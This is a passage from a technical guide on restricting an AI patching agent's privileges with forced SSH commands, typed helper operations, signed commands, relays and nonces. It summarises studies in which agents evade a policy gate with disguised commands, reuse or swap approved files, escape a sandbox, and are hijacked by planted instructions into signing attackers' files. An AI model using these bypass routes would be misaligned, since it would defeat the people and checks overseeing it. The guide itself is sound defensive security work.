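The command restriction on an SSH key, also known as a forced command, takes effect before sudo does. For the shop, the entry for the agent's key on web-17 could begin:

`restrict,from="192.0.2.10",command="sudo /usr/local/sbin/patch-helper"`

The SSH server starts the helper whatever command the agent requests. According to the OpenBSD manual for *sshd*, the OpenSSH server program, the host saves the text of the requested command in an environment variable called `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. Administrators who want one key to serve several purposes sometimes write a script that reads this variable. The restriction holds if the script checks the text against a short list of allowed commands, but if it passes the text to a shell, the agent can again run anything the account can.

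The `restrict` option turns off forwarding, terminals and some other features. Without it, a client that can run only one command on web-17 may still be able to reach other machines through it. The `expiry-time` option makes the host reject the key after a set date.

A forced command limits only logins that use that key. A process already running as `patcher` on web-17, perhaps through a flaw in another program, is not subject to the forced command, so the sudo rule also has to be narrow.

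### Linux capabilities and service limits

Sudo runs the whole helper as root, but Linux can also give a program only part of root's power. The manual page *capabilities(7)* describes how the kernel, the core of the operating system, divides that power into units called capabilities and can switch each one on or off separately. Giving a program one or two capabilities instead of full root access is meant to limit the damage an attacker can do by taking it over.

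How much less depends on the capability:

| Capability | What it permits | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` | Using network ports below 1024 | Pose as a standard service on an unused port |
| `CAP_SYS_BOOT` | Restarting the machine and loading a new kernel | Take the host offline, or possibly replace its kernel |
| `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` | Ignoring the permissions on files | Rewrite sudo's rules and become root |
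| `CAP_SETUID` | Switching to any account | Switch to root |
| `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Loading code into the kernel | Control the whole operating system |
| `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | A long list of administrative operations | Gain other capabilities by several routes |

The manual page says `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can plausibly be called "the new root". A 2012 article by the Linux news site LWN counted 167 places in the kernel that required it, about 30% of the capability uses examined. Because so many operations need it, developers often end up giving it to their programs. LWN adds that many other capabilities can also lead to full root access.

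OSAPI offers capabilities, including `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE`, as an alternative to sudo for file access. A program given that capability instead of sudo runs under an ordinary account and looks harmless in a process list, but an attacker who controls it can write to any file protected only by file permissions.

Systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, can set further limits. In OSAPI's configuration, `User=` sets the account the service runs under, `CapabilityBoundingSet=` limits the capabilities that the service and anything it starts can ever gain by running another program, and `PrivateTmp=` gives the service its own directory for temporary files. `NoNewPrivileges=` stops a service from gaining rights by running a program such as sudo, but OSAPI has to leave it off because its background program uses sudo.

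A helper that runs continuously as its own service avoids this conflict. Other programs send it requests through a local connection without gaining any rights themselves, so an administrator can turn on `NoNewPrivileges=` for them. The patch helper itself would be hard to restrict in the same way, because a package installer has to write to system directories and run installation scripts as root. The protection comes mainly from limiting which requests the helper accepts. A company could also use a second helper that only restarts the service, which would need far fewer rights.

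### Shell text and typed operations

The helper could accept a line of shell text and search it for dangerous commands before running it. This would suit language models, which are good at writing shell commands, and would cover tasks nobody had planned for.

A command filter inspects the raw line, while the shell expands it, removes quotation marks and rewrites parts of it before running anything, according to the security firm Adversa AI. A line that passes the filter can therefore become a command that the filter would have blocked. The firm found this weakness in most of the agents it studied, as reported in Security Affairs' *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*. Better parsing doesn't fully solve the problem. Some programs are harmless with one combination of options and destructive with another, so the filter would need to know the options of every program on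 the host.

The helper program on each host can accept typed operations instead of shell text. Each request names an operation from a fixed list, and each argument must have an expected type and an allowed value. The helper then builds the command itself. SysKnife, an open-source tool that lets AI agents administer Linux machines, works this way. Its developers say the model chooses from 192 typed actions and never supplies a command. Some actions run through a shell, but SysKnife constructs the text that the shell runs. A person approves each change in a separate terminal, where the model can't type, and gets a one-time receipt that the agent must present.

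Even so, 192 actions make a large interface, and an error in the code for any of them could let an attacker through. The shop's helper needs only two. A request to install a new release on web-17 might look like this:

```
{
  "operation": "install_approved",
  "package": "shop-web",
  "version": "4.2.1",
  "sha256": "9c1f...e07a",
  "approval": "A-3107"
}
```

The `sha256` field is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes of the package file. Changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash. The helper makes these checks:

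1. Sudo has already established that the caller is `patcher`. The helper reads a limited number of bytes and refuses the request if a field is missing, repeated or unknown.
2. It looks up the operation in its list of two.
3. It compares the package, version and hash with a file of approved releases that only root can change. It also refuses any version older than the installed one, because a genuine old package can bring back a known flaw.
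4. It looks up the approval, which must be for web-17 and this hash, and must be neither expired nor used.
5. It downloads the package from the company's own package source into a directory that only root can write to, and computes the hash of what it received.
6. It records the approval as used and waits until the record is safely on the disk.
7. It starts the package installer directly, without a shell, using a list of arguments that it has built itself.
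8. It writes the outcome to the log and returns a short result to the agent.

The helper installs nothing if a check fails or it can't complete one. It could look up the approved version itself, but the extra fields let it refuse a request written for an earlier release. The approval has to reach the helper by a route that the agent can't alter, and a later section explains how signatures make that possible.

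Typed operations are much less useful for open-ended work, such as finding out why the checkout page is slow. The company can let the agent investigate such faults with a read-only account and have a person make any repair the list doesn't cover. If the same repair is needed repeatedly, it can add an operation for it.

### How much protection each layer gave in one experiment

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how much several of these controls help. Jing, an independent researcher, built a system in which a planner proposes an action and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate accepts both shell text and typed requests. The experiment assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent sends but cannot change the gate, its rules or the log.

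The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation so that the gate does not recognise it
- 31 attempts to change an action after its approval, or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a log that the system can't write to

Jing ran them against eight variants of the system on one Windows 11 machine. The main results come from the disguised operations. Five of the 122 could not have run under any variant, so the calculation of "effective attack success" leaves them out:

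| Variant | Attacks permitted, out of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Text filter | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full design | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full design with a file check before execution | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The text filter stopped more than half of the attacks, but 51 still got through. The full design stopped 15 more, but it differs from the filter in several ways, so the results don't show which change was responsible. Another variant accepted only typed requests and permitted 4 of the 18 attacks that could take that form. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 45%. Jing's typed requests can name any file path, which gives an attacker many more options than a helper that handles only one package and one service.

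The clearest gain came from the sandbox, which restricts where a process can write regardless of how the command is worded. Adding it to an otherwise identical variant stopped 27 of the 36 remaining attacks. Jing acknowledges that this protection comes from the operating system rather than the new design.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 (7.6%) had a real effect. The close match between the two rates is largely a coincidence, because the model had predicted that five other attacks would succeed. Three of the successful attacks only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover test files made another hard to interpret. In the fifth, the agent escaped the sandbox by deleting a file on a different disk volume, where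 the sandbox blocked writing but not deleting.

A further comparison supports the claim that the sandbox itself made the difference. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with the sandbox on and with it off. Of these, 45 ran only with the sandbox off, and none ran only with it on.

The sandbox also caused every refusal of legitimate work. The model first gave 11 refusals out of 54 (20.4%), but five of these were read-only tasks that the model had wrongly treated as writes. The remaining six were real, and Jing traces them to folders where the gate allowed work but which the sandbox kept closed. Aligning the folder lists of the gate and the sandbox should remove many of these refusals without weakening the gate.

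### Asking the model to be careful

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace these controls. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were instructed to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 of the cases five times. Based on the majority of the five answers, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks (89.8%), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56 (94.9%) and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Counting every usable answer individually, the three models together permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations.

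These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. But the models were told to ask, so a model that did so would count as having permitted the attack. The same rule applies to the gate, and both would probably stop more attacks if a careful person answered the requests. The comparison is also rough because the models judged only a sample of the cases.

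A more reliable finding is that the models often answered the same case differently. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in only 49% to 71% of cases, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable. The gate always gives the same decision for the same action and rules.

### What an approval has to cover

In Jing's first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and then run it. In a test with real files, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

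Jing fixed this by having the gate record a file's hash when it approves the file, and having both the gate and the executor recompute the hash before the file runs. In a comparison of variants that isolates the executor's check, adding that check raised the number of blocked attempts in the group of 31 from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). After the fix, none of the seven file replacements ran. The check made no difference to the 117 disguised attacks, because the bytes that ran were the same ones the gate had wrongly approved.

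A later version still let agents reuse approvals, blocking only 77.8% of attempts. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%. The executor itself now records the use, so a failure in a later step can't leave the approval available. This is why the patch helper marks A-3107 as used before it starts the installer.

### When the log loses entries

The log in Jing's system records every decision, and the gate checks it to see whether an agent has already used an approval. The log was complete when only one process wrote to it, but it lost 9.7% of its records when two processes wrote at once and 31.3% when eight did. If a missing record showed that an agent had used an approval, the agent could use that approval again.

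Using a lock to let only one process write at a time, and forcing each record onto the disk, stopped the losses in further tests with up to eight writers. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. That delay is acceptable for a patch helper that handles a few requests a week, but a central log for 40 hosts would have many writers and should be tested the same way.

The system also slowed down as the log grew. Finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds when the log had 50,000 lines. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach that length in a month or two. Reading the log backwards cut the time for recent approvals to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, so an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly presenting very old approvals.

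Running the benchmark exposed four defects that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. Three were the file replacement, the reusable approval and the lost records. The fourth was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like strict security in the summary figures.

Jing wrote both the system and the benchmark, and the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker could study each refusal and try something new, so real attacks might succeed more often. The system also failed closed in only 28 of the 32 fault cases. Many of the disguises depend on how Windows and its PowerShell command language handle file paths, so the percentages don't apply to the shop's Linux servers. The experiment didn't cover attacks through several cooperating agents or through a tampered software package. It also used only one machine, so it could not test what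 happens when an agent sends the same bad request to 40 machines.

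## Signing each command and sending it through a relay

The helper on web-17 installs a release only if it finds a matching approval, and the approval has to arrive by a route that the agent cannot alter. With 40 hosts, a person can't deliver the approvals to each one by hand. Signing each command solves this problem because the cryptographic signature proves that a particular key approved the command and that nobody has changed it since.

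So far the agent has logged in to each host directly over SSH. Many companies instead put a relay between the agent and the hosts. Each host opens an outgoing connection to the relay and waits for commands, so it doesn't have to accept incoming connections. The relay can also hold a command for a host that is offline, but every command now passes through one machine.

### From the agent's request to the helper

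Suppose the staff have approved release 4.2.1 of the shop's package for web-17, under approval number A-3107. The command travels like this:

1. The agent emits a tool call to install the release on web-17. The harness sends the request to a signing service on another machine and identifies itself with the agent's certificate.
2. The signing service applies its policy. It checks that this agent may install packages on web-17, that A-3107 covers this exact release and host, and that not too many hosts are already out of service.
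3. If the request passes, the service adds the agent's name, the time and a nonce (a value used once, so that the host can recognise a copy). It signs the result with a private key that only the service can use.
4. The harness gives the signed command to the relay, which forwards it to web-17.
5. A verifier on web-17 checks the signature against a public key that an administrator installed there. It then checks the recipient, the times and the nonce.
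6. The privileged helper makes its own checks and starts the installer.

The agent chooses only the operation, the host and the arguments. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) divides the work the same way in a protocol for messages between agents. The agent writes the content, and the signer sets the identifier, time and nonce. The signer also refuses any message that names a sender other than the connected one.

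The verifier should be part of the helper, or at least run under an account that `patcher` can't control. If the verifier ran as `patcher` and the helper relied on its result, an intruder in that account could skip the signature check.

The signing service can also enforce the limit of four hosts out of service at a time. A relay could collect signed commands and release them all at once, so the service should sign only a few at a time, set each to expire quickly, and wait for the hosts to report back before signing more.

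### What each field prevents

The command that reaches web-17 could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "shop.command.v1",
  "sender": "patching-agent",
  "recipient": "web-17",
  "operation": "install_approved",
  "arguments": {
    "package": "shop-web",
    "version": "4.2.1",
    "sha256": "9c1f...e07a",
    "approval": "A-3107"
  },
  "issued": "2026-12-05T02:10:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T02:15:00Z",
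  "nonce": "b7e2...41d9",
  "key": "shop-signer-3",
  "signature": "Qm4x...7A=="
}
```

The signature covers every other field. Leaving out any one of them gives an attacker on the relay, or sometimes anyone at all, a new option:

| Field left out | What the omission permits |
|---|---|
| `sender` | A command signed for the backup job looks the same as one signed for the patching agent, so web-17 can't apply different rules to them and its log doesn't show who asked |
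| `recipient` | The relay can deliver web-17's command to the other 39 hosts |
| `operation` | The relay can choose what the host does with the arguments |
| `arguments` | The relay can substitute another release, and only the helper's own list of approved releases stands in the way |
| `issued` and `expires` | The relay can keep a restart command and deliver it months later, on the busiest day of the year |
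| `nonce` | The relay can deliver the same restart again and again until it expires |
| `key` | The host has to try every key it trusts, and may accept a signature from a key it trusts only for some other purpose |
| `signature` | Anyone who can get a message to the host can write a command |

(The `type` field prevents a different kind of mix-up, which comes up below.)

A relay can change any field that the signature doesn't cover, so an unsigned field is no better than a missing one. NetDefense, a service for managing firewalls remotely, avoids this problem because each firewall acts only on fields in the signed part of the message.

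The host uses the `key` field only to look up an entry in its own list of trusted keys. If web-17 accepted any public key that arrived with a command, an attacker could sign a command with a new key and send the matching public key with it.

The sender's identity can also be tied to a machine. The design document for x0x (2026), a network over which agents run commands on one another's computers, requires the receiving host to recognise both the agent and the machine it runs on. A thief who copies the agent's key to another machine fails that check. If the check passes, the host runs the requested command only if it matches a list of exact commands allowed for that pair, and it does so without a shell. If the list is malformed, the receiving program does not start.

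### Why encrypting the connections is not enough

The connections to and from the relay would normally use TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages. TLS detects tampering and proves the server's identity. But it protects only one connection at a time, as *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out, and here there are two. The first ends at the relay, which decrypts the command, and the second runs from the relay to web-17. The second connection lets web-17 verify that the relay sent the command, but not that the relay received the same command, or any command at all, from the signing service.

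A relay could instead pass along encrypted bytes it can't read, as when an administrator connects over SSH through an intermediate machine. The host is then still protected against tampering. But both ends have to be online at the same time, so the relay can't store a command for later. The host also has no proof of who sent the command once the connection closes.

Signed commands still need TLS, because anyone who sees a signed command can read it, and TLS at least hides it from eavesdroppers on the network. A hostile relay can also still drop or delay signed commands. It could withhold a security patch from web-17 and report that the installation succeeded, so the host's reports need signatures too. In NetDefense's design, each firewall generates its own private key, which never leaves the firewall, and uses it to sign responses. Anyone forging a report of success would then need that key,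 although an intruder with root on the firewall could use it.

### The Salt flaw of 2020

Salt is an open-source tool for managing large numbers of servers. Each server runs a program called a minion, which carries out commands as root from a central machine called the master. In 2020, the security firm F-Secure found a flaw (CVE-2020-11651) that let someone without credentials issue those commands.

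According to F-Secure's *SaltStack authorization bypass*, the master mistakenly exposed two functions in addition to those it was meant to offer to callers who had not logged in. One put a message into the queue from which the connected servers, called minions, take their commands. The other returned the secret key that the master's root user used for administrative commands. Anyone who could connect to the right port on the master could therefore run any command as root on the master and all its minions.

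F-Secure's scan found more than 6,000 masters exposed to the public internet. The firm expected any competent attacker to have a reliable exploit within 24 hours and published no example code. The Register's *Salt peppered with holes?* (2020) reported on 30 April that the patches had come out the night before. Attackers used the flaw, and the US government added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021, according to NIST's record.

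Encrypting traffic between the master and the minions could not have helped, because the forged commands came from the real master over its normal connection. Having the master sign commands automatically would probably have failed too, because it treated the messages in its queue as its own. The minions needed to require a signature from a key that the master could not use on its own. That key could not have been stored in an ordinary file on the master, because a second flaw that F-Secure reported at the same time let attackers read and write files there.

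If the shop's relay had a flaw like Salt's, an attacker could read the commands and block patches to all 40 hosts. But the attacker would still need a command from the signing service to install anything.

### One meaning for each signature

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, but the same command can be written as many different sequences. The message above is in JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields and the spaces between them don't matter. If the relay reads the message and writes it out again with the fields in another order, the signature no longer matches.

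Canonical encoding fixes this by allowing only one way to write each message. Ghosh uses RFC 8785, which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and gives each number one form. The signer and the verifier both convert the message to this form before signing or verifying it. Alternatively, the signer can treat the command as a block of bytes that every relay must forward unchanged.

The opposite problem, in which two programs read the same bytes differently, is more dangerous because the verifier may approve one command while the helper runs another. If a message contains the field `recipient` twice, first with web-17 and then with web-18, some JSON readers keep the first value and some keep the last. Ghosh gives several real examples. One widely used function reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while the one in macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1. One JSON reader treats the number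 1e400 as infinity and another treats it as an error.

Ghosh's remedy is to reject any message that two programs could interpret differently, including any with repeated field names. Two separately written verifiers then agreed on all 926 test messages. Web-17 also reads each message only once and passes the result to the helper, so that no second program has to interpret the message.

Labels prevent a valid signature on one kind of statement from being accepted as a signature on another kind. For example, the shop's signing service might sign its log entries as well as its commands. If it refused a request to restart web-17, it might sign a log entry with the same fields as a command. Without a label, the relay could deliver that entry to web-17, which would find a valid signature and carry out the refused restart.

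The `type` field in the sample message serves this purpose, and the verifier must reject any value except `shop.command.v1`. Ghosh adds the label to the bytes just before signing and uses different labels for messages and grants of authority. A sender can't choose the label, because a message that arrives with its own label field is invalid. Using a separate key for each kind of statement would also work, as long as every host has a record of what each key is for.

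### One shared key, forty keys or a key pair

The signing service could authenticate its commands with a shared secret instead of a private key. In HMAC, the usual method, the sender computes a short code from the message and the secret, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. This is fast and simple, but the receiver needs the secret too, so anyone who can check a command can also forge one.

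With public-key signatures, a host can check a signature without being able to make one. The signing service keeps the private key, and each host needs only the public key. Strictly speaking, HMAC produces an authentication code rather than a signature, but Backman and colleagues use "signature" for both.

The difference shows when an intruder gets root on web-17 and reads every key stored there:

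| Arrangement | Key material on web-17 | Commands the intruder can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One HMAC key for all hosts | The shared secret | Commands to any of the 40 hosts |
| One HMAC key per host | The secret for web-17 | Commands to web-17 only |
| Public-key signatures | The service's public key | None |

If all the hosts share one key, an intruder who breaks into any of them can forge commands to the whole fleet, provided that the intruder can get those commands to the other hosts through the relay or some other way. By the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of someone obtaining the shared key in a given year is about one in three.

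Giving each host its own secret key limits the damage from a break-in almost as well as using public keys does. An intruder who already controls web-17 gains no new access by forging commands to it. But forgery does weaken the evidence afterwards, because the intruder can produce an authenticated order to wipe the disk that appears to come from the signing service, and nobody can prove from the message alone that the service never sent it.

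The difference is larger if the relay also checks commands before forwarding them, which helps catch mistakes early. With a secret key per host, the relay would need all 40 secrets to do this and could forge commands to every host. Public keys let it check every command without being able to forge any. NetDefense gives this as its reason for avoiding shared secrets. Its relay verifies signatures but holds no key that could create a command.

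None of these arrangements helps if an intruder takes over the signing service, because in each case it can command all 40 hosts. Public keys also create a risk when verifiers read the choice of algorithm from the message, as some do. An attacker can take the service's public key, which is no secret, use it as an HMAC secret and label the message as HMAC. If the verifier then uses the public key in its own HMAC calculation, it will get a match. Backman and colleagues recommend fixing the algorithm in advance instead of reading it from the message.

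Speed is a weak reason to choose HMAC here, since Ghosh's verifier takes about a millisecond per message, including the checks on attached evidence. NetDefense uses Ed25519, a common public-key algorithm, and x0x uses ML-DSA-65, a newer one also meant to withstand quantum computers.

### What DPoP covers

Some of the agent's requests go to web services rather than to the shop's own hosts. When the harness asks the load balancer to stop traffic to web-17, for example, it sends an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as internet standard RFC 9449, defines a way to make a stolen token useless on its own.

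The client generates a key pair, and the server that issues the token ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client then sends a new proof, a small message signed with the private key. It contains:

- the request method, such as GET or POST
- the web address, without the query that may follow a question mark
- the time of creation
- a unique identifier
- a hash of the access token

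The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key the token is bound to, and that the method, address and token match the request it received.

Fett and colleagues deliberately left the query, the headers and the body out of the proof, because web software often rewrites those parts and signing them reliably is hard. They require HTTPS and rely on TLS to protect the unsigned parts. That is reasonable for a direct connection, but a relay that decrypts the traffic can keep the proof and replace the body.

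How much this matters depends on the service. Railway's API uses a single address for all operations. If it used DPoP, the proofs for adding a domain and for deleting a volume would differ only in their time and identifier, so the relay could turn the first request into the second. An API with a separate address for each operation would be harder to abuse this way.

DPoP might still have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the token the agent found had been tied to a key the agent couldn't use, Railway would have refused the request. But DPoP wouldn't have helped if the key had been saved in the same file as the token. It also doesn't restrain a hijacked client, because code running in the client can have proofs made for any request.

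### What HTTP Message Signatures add

The standard by Backman and colleagues, RFC 9421, lets the sender choose which parts of a web request to sign. The sender lists the parts, writes their values in a fixed format and signs the resulting text. If the shop sent its commands as web requests, the text could be:

```
"@method": POST
"@path": /hosts/web-17/commands
"content-digest": sha-256=:kV3b...9Qw=:
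"@signature-params": ("@method" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796436600;expires=1796436900;nonce="b7e2...41d9";keyid="shop-signer-3";tag="shop-command"
```

The last line lists the signed parts, then the creation and expiry times in seconds since 1970, the nonce, the key identifier and a label. A relay can add routing headers or reorder existing ones without breaking the signature.

The signature covers the body only indirectly. The sender puts a hash of the body in the `Content-Digest` header and signs that header. The receiver has to verify the signature and check that the hash in the header matches one recomputed from the body that arrived. If the receiver doesn't compare the hashes, an attacker can replace the body and leave the header unchanged, and the signature will still verify.

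This flexibility means more work for whoever sets up the receiver. A signature over the method alone is valid under the standard but protects almost nothing, so web-17 has to require the signature to cover a particular list of parts. It also has to require a key it trusts for this purpose, because an attacker can attach a valid signature made with their own key. The label helps the receiver find the relevant signature, but an attacker can copy the label.

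A receiver can also ignore signatures altogether and still appear to work, because every genuine request succeeds. Developers sometimes turn the check off while debugging. Backman and colleagues therefore advise testing with bad signatures as well as good ones.

The shop's own format works well for the patching commands because each signed message is self-contained. It can wait in a queue, travel over a protocol other than HTTP, and be logged with its signature intact. HTTP Message Signatures suit a service that already accepts web requests and can't easily adopt a new message format.

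### If the agent can have anything signed

None of this protects against a hijacked agent that can get any command signed. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in a log that causes the agent to restart all 40 servers. Each host then receives a genuine, unaltered and recent command, and every check passes. In Ghosh's words, a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". Signet's developers describe the signature their tool adds to agents' tool calls as proof that a key signed an intent to call a certain tool with certain arguments at a certain time. The signature doesn't block bad actions or prove that the receiving server carried out the call.

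Ghosh tested how much a sender's signature helps when the sender's message is false. The test used 712 false messages between agents, such as a claim that tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. Models of six existing protocols, one of them based on HTTP Message Signatures, each accepted between 504 and all 712 of the messages. Ghosh's protocol, which requires records that the agent can't write, accepted 10. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so the test may favor the protocol. The other protocols' failure is less surprising because most of them check who sent a message but not whether it is true.

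Keeping the key out of the agent's reach is not enough either. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) let three models request signatures from a key that they could use but not copy. The material the models read contained planted instructions to sign an attacker's file. With no check before signing, the models did so in 18 of 108 trials. In another 36 trials, the attack aimed to steal a key from an ordinary file and succeeded 8 times, for a total of 26 successes in 144 trials, or 18.1%.

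Sambrook and Sovio then added a series of checks that a request must pass before it reaches the key, and no attack succeeded in another 144 trials. In the most important check, a person or a trusted program registers the hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything, through a route that the agent can't reach. The signer refuses every other document. This rule almost guarantees that attacks fail, so the result is little evidence of how well the signer would judge an unfamiliar request. It does show that the agent's susceptibility stops mattering when someone has specified the correct document in advance. The models attempted 10 legitimate tasks with the checks on, and the checks blocked none of them.

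Nobody can register a hash for a document that doesn't exist yet. For such cases, Sambrook and Sovio use a second language model, which compares the request with the user's original instruction. Its performance depended heavily on the wording:

- When the user asked for `contract.txt` and the attacker substituted `appendix_b.txt`, the judge blocked all 60 attempts.
- When the attacker's file had the name `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge approved all 60.
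- When the user had only said to sign whatever in the inbox needed signing, the judge approved all 264 requests.

In the open-ended case, only a fixed rule that sends such requests to a person for approval stopped the attacks. The experiment counted an attack as blocked once it was waiting for approval, so it doesn't measure how often a tired administrator would approve an attack.

### A signer that applies policy first

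For the shop, these results favour the signing service described above, which decides before it signs and has its own copy of the rules. It suits patching well because the staff approve a release by its hash before the agent starts work, and the service compares each request with that approval. If a planted instruction tells the agent to install something else, the service signs nothing, and if it tells the agent to restart every server, the service signs at most four commands before it stops and waits.

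The service must be the only route to a valid command. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if ordinary tools on the agent's machine can use the same key, an agent with a shell can get signatures without passing the checks. An old SSH key with broad sudo rights would also defeat the design, since the agent could use it to run unsigned commands. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls on a separate machine, acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the agent's software can bypass the component that asks for permission. The 40 hosts close that gap by refusing unsigned commands.

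In an early draft of Ghosh's protocol, an agent could give a harmless file-reading call the name `refund-81-approved`, get a person to approve it, and then present the approval as consent to a refund. The signing service should therefore use the call's actual operation and arguments to write the description that the approver sees. Before signing a command, it should check that the command has the same operation and arguments.

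A hijacked agent can still request anything the policy allows, even at the worst possible moment. Like any policy that examines one call at a time, the one in *aiAuthZ* can permit calls that together produce a result nobody wanted. For example, an agent allowed to read a configuration file and post status messages could publish a password stored in the file.

The facts behind an approval can also change after it is given. Ghosh's protocol accepted 10 false messages, and all of them cited a real but outdated event, such as a test that had passed before a code change made it fail. Similarly, the signing service may hold a valid approval for a release in which someone has since found a flaw. A short expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

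The policy itself may also be wrong. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that when a system runs policy checks inside protected hardware and signs a record of each one, outsiders can verify that a check ran but not that the policy was good. The signing service also becomes the most valuable target in the company, because whoever controls it can sign any command. Storing its key in hardware stops an intruder from copying the key, but not from using it while they have access to the service.

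### Two current designs

NetDefense and Emisar both send privileged commands through a central service to programs on remote machines. The descriptions below come from their developers and are not evidence that either system withstands attack.

NetDefense manages firewalls for human operators. An operator creates a task in the control plane, the central service that stores policies and tasks. The control plane signs the task and passes it to a separate relay. The relay checks the signature and forwards the task to the firewall, which checks the signature again before acting. By this account, an intruder on the relay, or one who can write false tasks into the database, can't make a firewall do anything.

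NetDefense acknowledges that an intruder who obtains the control plane's signing key can command every firewall. Its design has two other weaknesses. A firewall gets the public keys it will trust from the relay when it first connects, so a relay already compromised by then might be able to supply false ones. The shop avoids this by having an administrator install the key. NetDefense also offers interactive sessions, in which the relay passes bytes back and forth and individual commands are not signed.

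Emisar is for AI agents. The agent picks from a catalogue of declared actions with typed arguments, much like the shop's helper with its two operations. Emisar's control plane applies the policy and waits for a person's approval where the policy requires it. A program on the host, called the runner, then checks that the action's definition has not changed and that the arguments are valid before running the command.

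In the standard arrangement, the runner relies on the control plane to decide whether an action may go ahead. An intruder in the control plane could therefore trigger actions that the policy forbids, but only those the host's owner has installed. That set is much smaller than "any command as root", unless the owner has installed the optional shell actions, which Emisar's developers advise against on production machines.

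Emisar has an optional setting in which the runner also requires a signature from the program that connects the agent to Emisar. This program runs on the customer's side and signs each request with its own key. According to Emisar's developers, the control plane then can't invent or widen a request. A hijacked agent could still get a harmful request signed, because the signature proves only where the request came from, but the control plane's policy would have to allow it. To run a forbidden action, an attacker would need to control both the control plane and the agent's side.

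NetDefense's control plane holds both the policy and the signing key, while Emisar's option separates them. The shop's signing service, as described here, also holds both. The shop could reduce this concentration of power by making the hosts require two signatures, one from the signing service and one from the harness. It would then have a second key to manage, and a failure of either service would stop all patching.

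## Stopping a command from being run twice

A command's signature stays valid no matter how many times the relay delivers the command. Some repeats do no harm. For example, if web-17 already runs release 4.2.1, installing it again changes nothing. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Restarting the service isn't idempotent, because every restart interrupts customers. The host therefore needs a way to tell a new restart command from a copy of an old one.

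### Timestamps and nonces

The sender can write the time into each command, and the host can reject any command whose time differs from its own clock by more than a set tolerance. This requires no storage, but the host will accept any number of copies that arrive within that tolerance.

The host stores the nonce of every command it accepts and refuses any command whose nonce is already stored. If this were the only check, the host would have to keep every nonce forever, since a copy might arrive years later. Most systems therefore add a time check that rejects old copies, so the host only has to store recent nonces.

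Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to services on a company network, is the established example of how to reject repeated messages. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), the internet standard RFC 4120, describes how a client proves its identity with an authenticator, a short encrypted message containing its name and the time to the microsecond. The server rejects the authenticator if that time differs from its own clock by more than a set limit, such as five minutes. It also keeps a replay cache, which lists the server, client and time from each recent authenticator, and rejects any match. The time therefore also serves as the nonce. A client with a coarse clock can give two genuine requests the same time, in which case the server will reject one of them, a problem that a random nonce avoids.

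Suppose a host much busier than web-17 receives 20 commands a second and accepts those dated within 30 seconds of its own clock, before or after. A command dated 12:00:30 passes the time check from 12:00:00 to 12:01:00. If it arrives at 12:00:00, a copy can pass for the next 60 seconds, so the host has to store the command's nonce for that long. The list then holds at most 20 × 60 = 1,200 nonces, or about 19 kilobytes if each is 16 bytes long.

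Developers can easily store nonces for too short a time. Microsoft's *agentmesh*, a library for controlling agents, has separate settings for the time tolerance and how long to keep a nonce. Its tests use 60 seconds for the first and 120 for the second, but the code also accepts 60 for both. A command dated 50 seconds ahead would then pass the time check for 110 seconds, but its nonce would disappear after 60, so an attacker would have 50 seconds to replay it.

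The host should verify the signature before it stores a nonce, or strangers could fill the list with nonces from forged messages. It should also look up and store the nonce in one indivisible step, because two copies that arrive together might otherwise both pass. The agentmesh code does both.

A host that limits the size of its nonce list needs a rule for when the list is full. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for checking traffic between agents and their tools, sets a default limit of 10,000 nonces and a window of five minutes, enough for about 33 messages a second. When the list exceeds the limit, the specification recommends immediately removing expired nonces, but it has no rule for a list that is still too long afterwards. If a host deleted unexpired nonces to make room, the commands that carried them could be run again. To fail closed, the host should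 refuse new commands until enough nonces have expired.

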